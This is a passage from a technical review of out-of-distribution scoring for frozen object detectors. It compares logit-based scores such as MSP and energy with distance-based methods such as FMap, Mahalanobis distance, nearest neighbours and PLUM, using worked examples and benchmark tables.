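| Top sigmoid confidence | 0.12 | 0.73 | B |

In box A, no class is likely, but the first is far ahead of the others. The first two classes in box B are both likely, with the first slightly ahead. Box A gets the higher MSP, and so is scored as more familiar, because MSP depends only on the differences between the class logits. Adding 3 to each of A's logits would raise its top confidence from 0.12 to 0.73 but leave its MSP at 0.96.

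This conflict can happen in practice when the confidence threshold is low. Martinez-Seras and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for their selected MSP system, which would let box A through, so the system could accept a box with a confidence of 0.12 and flag one with 0.73. MSP was still the best of the three logit-based scores they tested on YOLOv8, ahead of energy and ODIN. For a given U-F1, it also generally preserved mAP better than their own feature-based score, FMap. One possible reason is that the detector has already used the top confidence to choose which boxes to output, so competition between the classes adds information that the confidence lacks. For example, an unfamiliar animal might partly activate both "horse" and "cow".

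Lee and colleagues leave MSP and energy out of their tests on Deformable DETR because its head uses sigmoids. Both scores can still be computed there, but a score that works on a softmax head needs to be tested again on a sigmoid head.

A softmax head also requires deciding what to do with the background logit. Lee and colleagues keep a Faster R-CNN box if its largest softmax probability among the known classes reaches the confidence threshold. If MSP uses the same softmax, it equals the confidence the detector already reported, so every box from their PASCAL-VOC detector would have an MSP between the threshold, 0.5728, and 1. For energy, it makes sense to leave the background logit out of the sum, because otherwise strong evidence for background would make a box look more like a known object.

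### Results on a frozen Faster R-CNN

Lee and colleagues ran three of these scores on the same frozen Faster R-CNN and the same boxes, using the VOS benchmark. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95:

| ID dataset | OoD images | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 83.20 / 72.04 | 83.25 / 57.73 | 83.55 / 57.40 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 81.44 / 74.57 | 82.64 / 59.47 | 82.64 / 59.70 |
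| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 75.85 / 80.77 | 74.43 / 62.80 | 77.47 / 60.03 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 77.10 / 79.04 | 76.20 / 59.45 | 79.23 / 55.95 |

The three scores have almost the same AUROC on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, but their FPR95 differs widely. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes, MSP flags about 340 of the 1,216 OoD boxes and energy flags about 518, with the same number of false alarms on ID boxes. Since their AUROC is nearly equal, MSP probably flags more OoD boxes than energy at stricter thresholds, where the system rejects more known objects. Few users would choose such a threshold, so energy is the better of the two for this detector.

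The scores can also pick up differences between photograph collections, a known problem with this benchmark. Lee and colleagues tested for this by replacing the ID boxes with MS-COCO boxes that correctly contain PASCAL-VOC classes. The AUROC changed by only 2.1 points for MSP, 0.9 for ODIN and 1.2 for energy. They also placed boxes of the same size on empty background in ID and OoD images, where a score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50. With BDD100K, MSP was within 6.4 points of 50, but energy was 13.7 and 15.4 points away for the two OoD collections. Energy's result on driving scenes therefore partly reflects the scene, though these figures don't show whether this raised or lowered its AUROC.

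Montoya and colleagues tested MSP, energy and GEN on Faster R-CNN with the cleaned images of their own benchmark. For the PASCAL-VOC detector, GEN had the highest AUROC on all four image sets, between 82.8 and 87.4. Energy was one to two points lower, and MSP reached only 70.5 to 77.3. For the BDD100K detector on MS-COCO images, MSP had the highest AUROC at 80.0, followed by GEN at 78.8 and energy at 72.4. But MSP also had the worst FPR95, at 77.7, compared with 62.7 for GEN and 64.4 for energy.

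Lee and colleagues found the opposite order of MSP and energy on driving scenes, even though both teams used the detector weights published with VOS. The teams selected different images and chose their confidence thresholds by different rules, and their code may treat the background logit differently. A lead of a few AUROC points is therefore weak evidence that one logit-based score is better than another. Energy's advantage over MSP in FPR95 is more reliable because it appears in both studies and with both ID datasets.

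### When an unknown object produces confident logits

All of these scores fail if an unknown object strongly activates one known class and leaves the others low. For example, the giraffe labelled "horse" has logits like those of a real horse, and no formula that uses only the logits can separate two boxes with the same logits. LogitGap, too, would give the giraffe a large gap.

The reason lies in the last layer of the classifier, which turns a feature vector $h$ into logits by computing $z_k=w_k^{\top}h$ plus a constant, where $w_k$ is a learned weight vector for class $k$. Suppose the feature vectors have three entries, the weights are $(1,0,0)$ for "horse" and $(0,1,0)$ for "cow", and the constants are zero. A horse with features $(5,0,1)$ and a giraffe with features $(5,0,-4)$ both get the logits $(5,0)$ and an MSP of 0.993. The third entry separates them, but its weight is zero for both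 classes. In a standard Faster R-CNN, this feature vector has 1,024 entries and the PASCAL-VOC detector has 21 class outputs including background, so the features can change in at least 1,003 independent directions without affecting any logit.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, build a score around this missing information. They split the feature vector into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class $\hat y$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

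$$h_{\parallel}=\frac{w_{\hat y}^{\top}h}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y},\qquad h_{\perp}=h-h_{\parallel}$$

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class. The remainder doesn't affect that logit, but Yang and colleagues found that it tends to point in a similar direction across known images of the same class. In the example above, the remainder is $(0,0,1)$ for the horse and $(0,0,-4)$ for the giraffe, which point in opposite directions. CORE measures the cosine similarity between the remainder and its average direction for the predicted class, then adds this to the energy score after putting both on a common scale.

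It is a slight simplification to say that logit-based scores use only $h_{\parallel}$. The rest of the feature vector can still affect the logits of the other classes, which MSP and energy also use. Only the part perpendicular to every class's weight vector has no effect on any logit.

CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9 over five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, compared with 79.2 for MSP, 80.6 for energy and 81.0 for maximum logit. These results also concern whole images. Detector boxes may give different results because the confidence threshold has already removed many candidates with low or evenly matched logits. With a softmax threshold of 0.5728, the top class of every remaining box has a higher probability than all other outputs combined. The remaining unknown objects therefore disproportionately have confident logits, which makes them the hardest for a logit-based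 score to detect.

The results from Montoya and colleagues only partly support the expectation that objects resembling a known class are harder to flag than dissimilar ones. With the PASCAL-VOC detector, MSP had a lower AUROC on the near MS-COCO images (73.8) than on the far ones (77.3), but GEN had a higher AUROC on the near images (87.4) than on the far ones (84.5). A zebra may often activate "horse" less strongly than a real horse does, or activate other classes along with it, so that the logits contain enough evidence to flag it.

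## Scoring a box by its distance from known objects

A distance score measures how far a new box's features are from a stored description of the features of known objects. The description can be a few cluster centres, class averages with a matrix of how the features vary, or every training feature. The horse and the giraffe with identical logits have the feature vectors $(5,0,1)$ and $(5,0,-4)$, which are 5 apart. If most horses have a third entry near 1, the giraffe is far from all of those horses.

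### How FMap works

FMap, which Martinez-Seras and colleagues published in the journal *Neural Networks* in July 2026, stores cluster centres. The preparation uses the detector's own training images and their annotations:

1. Run the frozen detector on the training images and keep the correct predictions, meaning boxes with the right class and enough overlap with the annotation.
2. Note which stride made each prediction, and pool that stride's feature map inside the box. FMap uses RoIAlign with a 1 × 1 grid, so the box feature has one number per channel.
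3. Sort the box features by class and stride, and cluster each group separately.
4. Store the mean of each cluster as its centre.

Suppose a new box comes from stride $l$ and has the predicted class $\hat y$ and the box feature $f$. If $q_1,\dots,q_M$ are the centres stored for that class and stride, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{FMap}}=-\min_{m=1,\dots,M} d(f,q_m)$$

where $d$ is a distance. (The minus sign keeps higher scores for more familiar objects.) FMap flags the box as unknown if the distance is above a threshold for that class and stride, which normally lets 95% of the correct predictions pass.

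The 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and three YOLOv8 strides give 60 groups, so FMap stores 60 vectors with one centre per group, or 600 with ten. It compares a small horse predicted at stride 8 only with other horses from stride 8, not with a horse that fills the frame. PASCAL-VOC has 27,450 annotated objects, so a group contains at most about 458 on average, and groups for rare classes contain far fewer.

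Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested three distances:

$$d_{L_1}=\sum_i|f_i-q_i|,\qquad d_{L_2}=\sqrt{\sum_i(f_i-q_i)^2},\qquad d_{\cos}=1-\frac{f^{\top}q}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

L1 and L2 distances depend on both the direction and the length of a feature vector, while cosine distance depends only on the direction. For example, the cosine distance between $(0.1,0)$ and a centre at $(1,0)$ is 0, but the L2 distance is 0.9.

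### One centre or several

A single centre can misrepresent a class whose objects look different from different sides. Suppose a detector has two-dimensional features, and horses seen from the side lie around $(1,0)$ while horses seen from the front lie around $(0,1)$. The class mean is $(0.5,0.5)$, where there are no horses. An unknown object with that feature is at distance 0 from the mean, so it scores as more typical than any real horse. With one centre for each group, the same object is at distance $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ from both centres.

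Using two centres also allows a smaller threshold. If every horse lies within 0.2 of its group's centre, a threshold of 0.2 accepts them all. With only the class mean, the threshold has to be about 0.91 to reach the far side of both groups. The accepted region then has about ten times the area, and any unknown object in the extra space is accepted as a horse.

Martinez-Seras and colleagues tried four ways to choose the centres. The simplest puts a whole group into one cluster. The second, KMeans, assigns each feature to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until they settle. The third, HDBSCAN, groups features in densely packed regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. For both KMeans and HDBSCAN, they chose the settings with the best silhouette score, which is high when features are close to their own cluster and far from the next nearest one.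 This usually gave only two or three clusters, so the fourth way was KMeans with ten clusters.

These are some of their results for YOLOv8 at a confidence threshold of 0.01:

| Distance | Clusters per class and stride | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | U-F1, COCO-OoD | U-F1, COCO-Mix | A-OSE, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One | 0.637 | 0.272 | 0.146 | 483 |
| L2 | One | 0.640 | 0.287 | 0.148 | 470 |
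| Cosine | One | 0.640 | 0.287 | 0.148 | 470 |
| Cosine | HDBSCAN | 0.577 | 0.327 | 0.169 | 349 |
| L2 | Ten (KMeans) | 0.529 | 0.331 | 0.173 | 284 |
| Cosine | Ten (KMeans) | 0.529 | 0.331 | 0.173 | 285 |

With L2 distance, using ten centres instead of one raised U-REC on COCO-Mix from 0.127 to 0.186, so the detector found about 156 more of the 2,658 unknown objects. Precision fell slightly, from 0.177 to 0.162. Detection of known objects fell more, with mAP on PASCAL-VOC dropping from 0.640 to 0.529. Without any OoD score, the detector has an mAP of 0.750.

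That is a surprisingly large drop for thresholds meant to accept 95% of known objects. One likely reason is that Martinez-Seras and colleagues set the thresholds largely on the same training objects from which they computed the centres. In a cluster of five objects, each object makes up a fifth of the centre, so training objects lie closer to the centres than new objects of the same class do, especially in small clusters. The detector was also trained on these images, so their features may cluster unusually tightly. If this is right, computing the thresholds on images used for neither the detector nor the clustering would recover some of the lost mAP, but more unknown objects would also be accepted as known.

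### Is cosine distance better?

Martinez-Seras and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is better than L1 and L2 at recognising unknown objects and avoiding wrong labels. Their appendix doesn't support this for the basic version of FMap. With one cluster, L2 and cosine distance give the same results on all 12 measures at all three confidence thresholds reported there. With ten clusters, they differ by one object in A-OSE and by 0.001 in U-REC.

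Exact agreement on 36 numbers would be a remarkable coincidence if the features had different lengths. It is what one would expect if they all had length 1. For a feature $f$ of length 1 and a centre $q$ of length $r$,

$$\lVert f-q\rVert^2=1+r^2-2r\cos(f,q)$$

With a single centre, $r$ is constant, so the L2 distance rises exactly when the cosine falls, and both distances rank the boxes in the same order. The decisions are also the same, because FMap sets each threshold at a percentile of known objects. With ten centres, $r$ varies a little between centres, so the nearest centre can occasionally differ between the two distances. That would explain the difference of one object.

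However, Martinez-Seras and colleagues don't describe scaling the features to length 1. An error in the code or the table could also have produced the matching rows. Either way, cosine distance appears better in the basic version mostly because its configurations with high U-F1 use several clusters.

L2 and cosine distance give different results after supervised dimensionality reduction (SDR), a learned map to fewer dimensions. With one cluster and a confidence threshold of 0.01, switching from L2 to cosine distance reduced A-OSE from 424 to 206 and raised U-F1 on COCO-OoD from 0.333 to 0.389. It also reduced mAP on PASCAL-VOC from 0.581 to 0.477, so it rejected more known objects too.

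*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies nearest-neighbour distances to a related task, segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every part of an image. It reports that L2 worked best among the distances tried, so this evidence doesn't favour cosine distance either.

### Mahalanobis distance

L2 treats a difference of 1 the same in every direction, even if known objects vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. The standard version, as Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set it out, first computes a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes:

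$$\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f_i-\mu_c)(f_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature of training object $i$, $y_i$ is its class, $N_c$ is the number of objects in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The score of a new feature $f$ is

$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}=-\min_{c}\,(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the features of known objects have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, with no correlation. A feature that is 1 away from the class mean along the first axis has a squared distance of $(1/2)^2=0.25$, while one that is 1 away along the second has a squared distance of $(1/0.1)^2=100$. The second feature is far more unusual, but its L2 distance from the mean is the same as the first's.

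All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class may have too few objects to estimate its own. The features just before Faster R-CNN's logits have 1,024 entries, so the matrix has about a million. An estimate from a class with 458 objects would be unreliable and would have no inverse. Pooling the deviations of all classes from their means gives many more examples. The method then stores the class means and one matrix, or about 1.07 million numbers for the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes.

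However, the method assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean and that all the clouds have the same shape. The horses seen from the side and from the front violate the first assumption. Their class mean is still $(0.5,0.5)$, so a feature at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 whatever the covariance.

### Why the length of a feature matters

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works very well on some image classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, nearly all would have about the same length, close to $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$. In classifiers where the distance failed, the lengths varied much more than this, both within and between classes.

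The length of a feature therefore interferes with the score. Long features tend to get large distances even when they belong to known objects. A feature with a length near 0 is about as far from each class mean as the origin is, whatever its direction. If many known objects have larger distances than that, the short feature is scored as known. Müller and Hein found that this happened with, for example, single-colour images, which produce weak activations.

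Their remedy is to divide every feature by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

$$z=\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert_2}$$

They tested this on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, with five sets of OoD images. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5 to 34.9. For one version of SwinV2, a transformer-based classifier, it fell from 58.2 to 31.3 on NINCO, a set of images with known classes removed.

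Scaling the features made three of the 44 classifiers worse, including the standard ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5 to 52.0. This is a reason for caution because the Faster R-CNN in the VOS benchmark also has a ResNet-50 backbone. However, the architecture can't be the whole explanation, because scaling reduced FPR95 from 95.5 to 44.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together. Training for detection also changes the features, so only tests on a detector can show whether scaling helps there.

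### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A method can avoid assumptions about the shape of a class by keeping every training feature. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all features to length 1, sort the stored features by their L2 distance from the new feature $z$, and use the distance to the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

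A feature halfway between the two groups of horses is far from every stored feature, so it gets a low score without any clustering. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. But if $k$ is larger than the number of examples in a small group, the $k$-th neighbour of even a typical member lies in another group, so that member looks unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class but ten times as many classes.

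FMap falls between this method and using a single mean per class. If every training object were its own cluster, FMap would be a nearest-neighbour search with $k=1$ among training objects of the predicted class and stride.

This method needs more storage than the Mahalanobis distance. For a different step of their method, Lee and colleagues collected 13,453 boxes from about a quarter of the PASCAL-VOC training images, which suggests about 54,000 boxes in all. Storing 1,024 numbers for each box would take about 55 million numbers, roughly 50 times as many as the Mahalanobis distance needs. Ordinary hardware can still handle this, and Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

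Sun and colleagues also ran a statistical test on their classifiers' features, which rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. On a classifier trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.15, against 37.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis distance was much better on photographs of house numbers, at 9.24 against 27.97, but much worse on photographs of places, at 83.50 against 47.84. The paper's best nearest-neighbour results come from classifiers trained with a contrastive loss, which isn't an option for a detector that has to stay frozen.

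### PLUM's distance

PLUM uses a modified Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues take the 2,048-entry box feature from the last backbone stage and scale it to length 1, as Müller and Hein recommend. They compute the class means and the covariance from the detector's boxes on half of the training images. Unlike FMap, PLUM groups these boxes by predicted class without checking them against annotations. It can therefore use unlabelled images, but boxes with a wrong predicted class are also included in the class means.

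A covariance matrix for 2,048 entries has about 4.2 million numbers, and some directions in it will have a very small estimated variance just by chance. The inverse gives these directions enormous weight. PLUM therefore uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix $\Sigma_0$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_0+\rho\,m\,I,\qquad m=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)}{D}$$

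Here $D$ is the number of entries in a feature, so $m$ is the average variance. With $m=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, a direction with an estimated variance of 0.001 gets a new variance of 0.1009, and its weight in the distance falls from 1,000 to about 10. In a direction with a variance of 4, the weight barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.27.

The amount of shrinkage comes from the $n$ training boxes themselves:

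$$\rho=\frac{\min(\bar\beta^2,\delta^2)}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta^2=\lVert\Sigma_0-mI\rVert_F^2,\qquad \bar\beta^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert(z_i-\mu_{c_i})(z_i-\mu_{c_i})^{\top}-\Sigma_0\big\rVert_F^2$$

where $c_i$ is the predicted class of box $i$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The quantity $\bar\beta^2$ estimates the random error in $\Sigma_0$, and $\delta^2$ measures how far $\Sigma_0$ is from a multiple of the identity. With more boxes the random error falls, and so does $\rho$. No one has to tune it on OoD data.

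The raw score has the same form as before:

$$S_{\mathrm{raw}}=-\min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The complete PLUM score then ranks this value among known boxes of similar size and border contact.

### How stable the distances are on a frozen detector

Lee and colleagues ran the standard Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on two frozen detectors with the VOS benchmark. The table lists AUROC:

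| Detector | ID dataset | Mahalanobis, MS-COCO | Mahalanobis, OpenImages | Nearest neighbour, MS-COCO | Nearest neighbour, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | 57.98 | 55.40 | 84.74 | 81.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 88.09 | 87.06 | 90.11 | 90.83 |
| Deformable DETR | PASCAL-VOC | 50.44 | 49.12 | 59.51 | 57.05 |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | 79.89 | 83.42 | 87.61 | 91.58 |

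The Mahalanobis formula that gives a useful score on driving scenes is nearly useless on PASCAL-VOC. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, its FPR95 is 96.88%. This means that at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the known boxes, it flags only 38 of the 1,216 unknown ones, or about 3%. Flagging 5% of boxes at random would catch more of them.

Nearest neighbours are more stable on Faster R-CNN. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, their AUROC is about one point above the energy score's 83.55, and on BDD100K the gap is almost 13 points. The advantage doesn't carry over to Deformable DETR with PASCAL-VOC, where their AUROC is below 60. This is particularly poor because Lee and colleagues chose the number of neighbours and the stored features that worked best on each OoD set, which a real user couldn't do.

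The Mahalanobis distance also did poorly when judged by how many unknown objects it found. With Faster R-CNN on COCO-OoD, Martinez-Seras and colleagues report a U-F1 of 0.271 for the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.314 for MSP and 0.308 for energy.

Scaling the features and shrinking the covariance don't fix this on their own. Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's raw distance to the last layer before the logits, which is the layer the standard Mahalanobis score uses. With MS-COCO as the OoD set, the AUROC was 59.4 on PASCAL-VOC and 87.4 on BDD100K, close to the standard version's 57.98 and 88.09. So the remedy that worked on most of Müller and Hein's classifiers made little difference on this detector.

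Using features from the last backbone stage instead raised the AUROC to 74.0 and 93.5, but 74.0 is still well below what energy and nearest neighbours reach on PASCAL-VOC. Most of PLUM's remaining improvement on that dataset comes from the ranking step, because distances also vary with box size.

The Mahalanobis score is fragile because it depends heavily on where the boxes are placed. Lee and colleagues moved the boxes slightly at random, so that the new boxes overlapped the old ones with an average IoU of 0.64. With MS-COCO, the Mahalanobis score then lost 10.2 points of AUROC on PASCAL-VOC and 15.4 on BDD100K, while nearest neighbours lost 2.6 and 5.5. The complete PLUM score lost at most 0.6 points on any pairing.

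They also applied the empty-background check, where the ideal AUROC is 50. With BDD100K and OpenImages, the Mahalanobis score was 26.7 points from 50 and the nearest-neighbour score was 4.2 points from it. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 87.06 on that pairing is therefore probably due in part to the difference between driving scenes and other photographs. The nearest-neighbour result seems to depend more on the objects themselves.

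### The predicted class or the nearest class

FMap measures the distance only to centres of the predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance and PLUM use the nearest class, and nearest-neighbour scoring does not use class labels. The choice can affect the score when the predicted class is not the nearest one.

Suppose the detector labels a giraffe "horse", and its feature is at distance 6 from the horse centre but only 4 from the cow centre. FMap uses the distance to the predicted class, 6, while PLUM's rule would use the distance to the nearest class, 4. The two rules agree for most known objects, because their nearest class is also the predicted one. For unknown objects, taking the minimum over all classes can only reduce the distance, which makes them harder to separate from known objects. This effect should grow with the number of classes, because an unknown object has more chances to resemble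 one of them.

The opposite case is a real cow that the detector labels "horse". The cow is far from the horse centres, so FMap probably flags it as unknown. If the score is instead the minimum distance over all classes, the cow passes because it is close to the cow mean, and it keeps the wrong label. In a benchmark, FMap's flag counts as a false alarm because a cow is a known object. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels might still prefer FMap, because it flags the mislabelled box.

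Neither Martinez-Seras and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report a test that changes only this choice. Comparing their results can't isolate its effect, because FMap and PLUM also differ in detector, layer, distance and threshold. The test would take little compute, since both rules can use the same stored centres and the same boxes.

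## Reducing the number of feature dimensions

A distance score sums differences over every entry of a box feature, and a feature from the last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries. If an unknown object differs from known objects in only a few entries, ordinary variation in the rest can hide the difference. Mapping the features to fewer dimensions before measuring distance can reduce this problem. FMap does this in an optional step called supervised dimensionality reduction (SDR). SDR improves the detection of unknown objects but also rejects more known ones. In principle, such a mapping can also remove the differences that distinguish unknown objects from known ones.

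### Why many dimensions can weaken a distance

Suppose the entries of a known object's feature vary independently around the class mean, each with a standard deviation of 1. An unknown object varies in the same way, except that one of its entries is shifted by 3. With $D$ entries, the squared L2 distance of a known object from the class mean averages $D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. For the unknown object, the average is $D+9$:

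| Entries | Known, average (standard deviation) | Unknown, average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (2) | 11 | 95% |
| 32 | 32 (8) | 41 | 76% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 (64) | 2,057 | 54% |

The gap is always 9, but the noise grows with every added entry. With 2,048 entries the score is barely better than chance.

Distances between stored features also become more similar as the number of entries grows. In the same example, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two known objects equals the average when features have 2 entries, but is only 3% of the average when they have 2,048. The nearest neighbour is then hardly closer than a randomly chosen stored feature.

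More entries can help when they all carry evidence. If the unknown object were shifted by 0.5 in every entry, AUROC would rise from 56% with 2 entries to almost 100% with 2,048. Extra entries hurt when most of them add noise and only a few carry evidence. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that, in detectors, a distance dilutes evidence that lies in a few directions, even where a small trained classifier could still find it.

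Nearest-neighbour scores also suffer from hubness, in which a few stored features become the nearest neighbours of many others. An unknown object can then look close to known ones. Yang and colleagues attribute an AUROC of 44.8 on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to hubness, but their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. That test stored 1% of the training images, and storing all of them raised the AUROC to 77.8. The transformer's features also have only 768 entries, while a ResNet-50 with 2,048 entries reached 73.0 with the same 1%.

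Covariances are also hard to estimate when features have many dimensions. Suppose a feature has $D = 2{,}048$ entries and the true variance is 1 in every direction. With $n$ independent boxes, the estimated variances along the principal directions of the estimated covariance matrix will range roughly from $(1-\sqrt{D/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{D/n})^2$. For 4,096 boxes that is 0.09 to 2.9, so the Mahalanobis distance would give one direction 34 times the weight of another, although the two are equally variable. With 27,000 boxes, about the number PLUM has for PASCAL-VOC, the range narrows to between 0.53 and 1.6.

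A moderate number of examples may be enough in practice. Yang and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 features scaled to length 1. Its AUROC was 82.5 with 12,812 training images, about six per feature dimension, and 83.9 with a hundred times as many.

### PCA and LDA

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It computes the covariance matrix of all known features around their overall mean $\mu$, takes the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $U_d$, and replaces each feature $f$ by

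$$f'=U_d^{\top}(f-\mu)$$

PCA doesn't use class labels, so it may keep a direction that reflects only brightness, if brightness varies a lot between images, and drop a less variable direction that separates horses from cows.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use the labels. It looks for directions $w$ along which the class means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class:

$$\max_w\ \frac{w^{\top}S_B\,w}{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w},\qquad S_B=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^{\top}$$

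Here $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance around the class means, as in the Mahalanobis distance. LDA can find at most $K-1$ useful directions, because $K$ points span at most $K-1$ dimensions around their mean. For the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes, this would reduce 2,048 dimensions to at most 19.

### FMap's trained projection

PCA and LDA are linear, so each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. Martinez-Seras and colleagues instead use ivis, which trains a small neural network $g$ to compute the new features. This network is Siamese, meaning that it processes several inputs with the same weights so that a loss can compare the outputs.

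The comparison involves three features: an anchor $a$, a positive example $p$ that should end up close to it, and a negative example $n$ that should end up farther away. The standard triplet loss, of which ivis uses a variant, is

$$L=\max\big(0,\ d(g(a),g(p))-d(g(a),g(n))+m\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose the anchor is a horse that lies 3 from another horse and 2 from a cow. With a margin of 1, the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Once training has moved the horses to within 1 of each other and the cow to a distance of 4, the loss is 0.

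ivis picks the positive example from the anchor's nearest neighbours, and FMap sets the number of neighbours to 15. The supervised version adds a loss that uses the class labels to encourage clear boundaries between classes. FMap trains one network for each of YOLOv8's three strides, and each network outputs 32 numbers. The rest of FMap works as before, with clustering, distances and thresholds now in this 32-dimensional space.

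SDR therefore trains a small model, even though the detector stays frozen. The user needs labelled training images and must retrain the three networks for every new detector. Martinez-Seras and colleagues chose the 32 dimensions and 15 neighbours with a grid search but don't say which images they used. If they included the test images, the results below are somewhat optimistic.

### What SDR gained and what it cost

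The appendix by Martinez-Seras and colleagues allows comparisons in which only SDR changes. Each cell gives the value without SDR and then with it:

| Distance | Clusters | Confidence threshold | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | U-F1, COCO-OoD | U-F1, COCO-Mix | A-OSE, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One | 0.05 | 0.662 → 0.635 | 0.209 → 0.271 | 0.111 → 0.117 | 368 → 350 |
| L1 | One | 0.005 | 0.629 → 0.612 | 0.293 → 0.323 | 0.152 → 0.152 | 536 → 550 |
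| L2 | One | 0.01 | 0.640 → 0.581 | 0.287 → 0.333 | 0.148 → 0.161 | 470 → 424 |
| Cosine | One | 0.01 | 0.640 → 0.477 | 0.287 → 0.389 | 0.148 → 0.191 | 470 → 206 |
| Cosine | HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.577 → 0.478 | 0.327 → 0.388 | 0.169 → 0.190 | 349 → 211 |
| Cosine | Ten (KMeans) | 0.01 | 0.529 → 0.471 | 0.331 → 0.392 | 0.173 → 0.190 | 285 → 185 |

In every pair, SDR raised U-F1 on COCO-OoD and lowered mAP. The largest change came with cosine distance and one cluster. With that setup, the system flagged about 202 more of the 2,658 unknown objects on COCO-Mix and mislabelled 264 fewer, but mAP on PASCAL-VOC fell by 0.163, to well under two thirds of the plain detector's 0.750. The gains and losses were small with L1 distance, and A-OSE got slightly worse at the lowest confidence threshold.

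After SDR, the number of clusters has little effect. With cosine distance, U-F1 on COCO-OoD lies between 0.388 and 0.392 for all three clustering methods, and mAP between 0.471 and 0.478. One would expect this if the trained networks had already gathered each class into one compact group.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from a better feature space and how much from stricter rejection. FMap's thresholds, set largely on training objects, are probably too strict for new ones even without SDR. Networks trained on the same objects can make this worse, so more unknown objects get flagged even if the feature space is no better. AUROC would help separate the two effects, but Martinez-Seras and colleagues don't report it.

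Comparing configurations with similar mAP gives a partial check of whether SDR helps. At a confidence threshold of 0.01, L2 distance with SDR and one cluster has an mAP of 0.581, and cosine distance with HDBSCAN and no SDR has 0.577. Their U-F1 values are also close (0.333 and 0.327 on COCO-OoD, 0.161 and 0.169 on COCO-Mix), but the version without SDR has a lower A-OSE, 349 against 424. In this case, training three networks had no advantage over better clustering. Cosine distance with SDR reaches a higher U-F1 than any basic version of FMap in the appendix. However, MSP matches its U-F1 of 0.390 on COCO-OoD, has an mAP of 0.719, and requires no network training.

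### How a projection can delete the evidence

SDR learns to separate known classes from each other, which is different from separating them from everything else. Suppose a detector knows horses, cows and cars, in equal numbers, with class means at $(5,0,0)$, $(0,5,0)$ and $(-5,-5,0)$. Within each class, every entry has a standard deviation of 0.5. A giraffe with the feature $(5,0,4)$ is 4 units, or eight standard deviations, from the horse mean, so any reasonable distance score would flag it.

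LDA keeps two directions for three classes, and here they span the first two axes. The giraffe becomes $(5,0)$, exactly the horse mean, so its distance falls to 0. PCA with two components has the same problem. The variances along its three directions are about 25.3, 8.6 and 0.25, so it keeps 99% of the variance but drops the only axis on which the giraffe is unusual. A triplet loss doesn't encourage a network to keep the third axis either, because that axis doesn't separate the known classes and adds a little to the distance between two horses.

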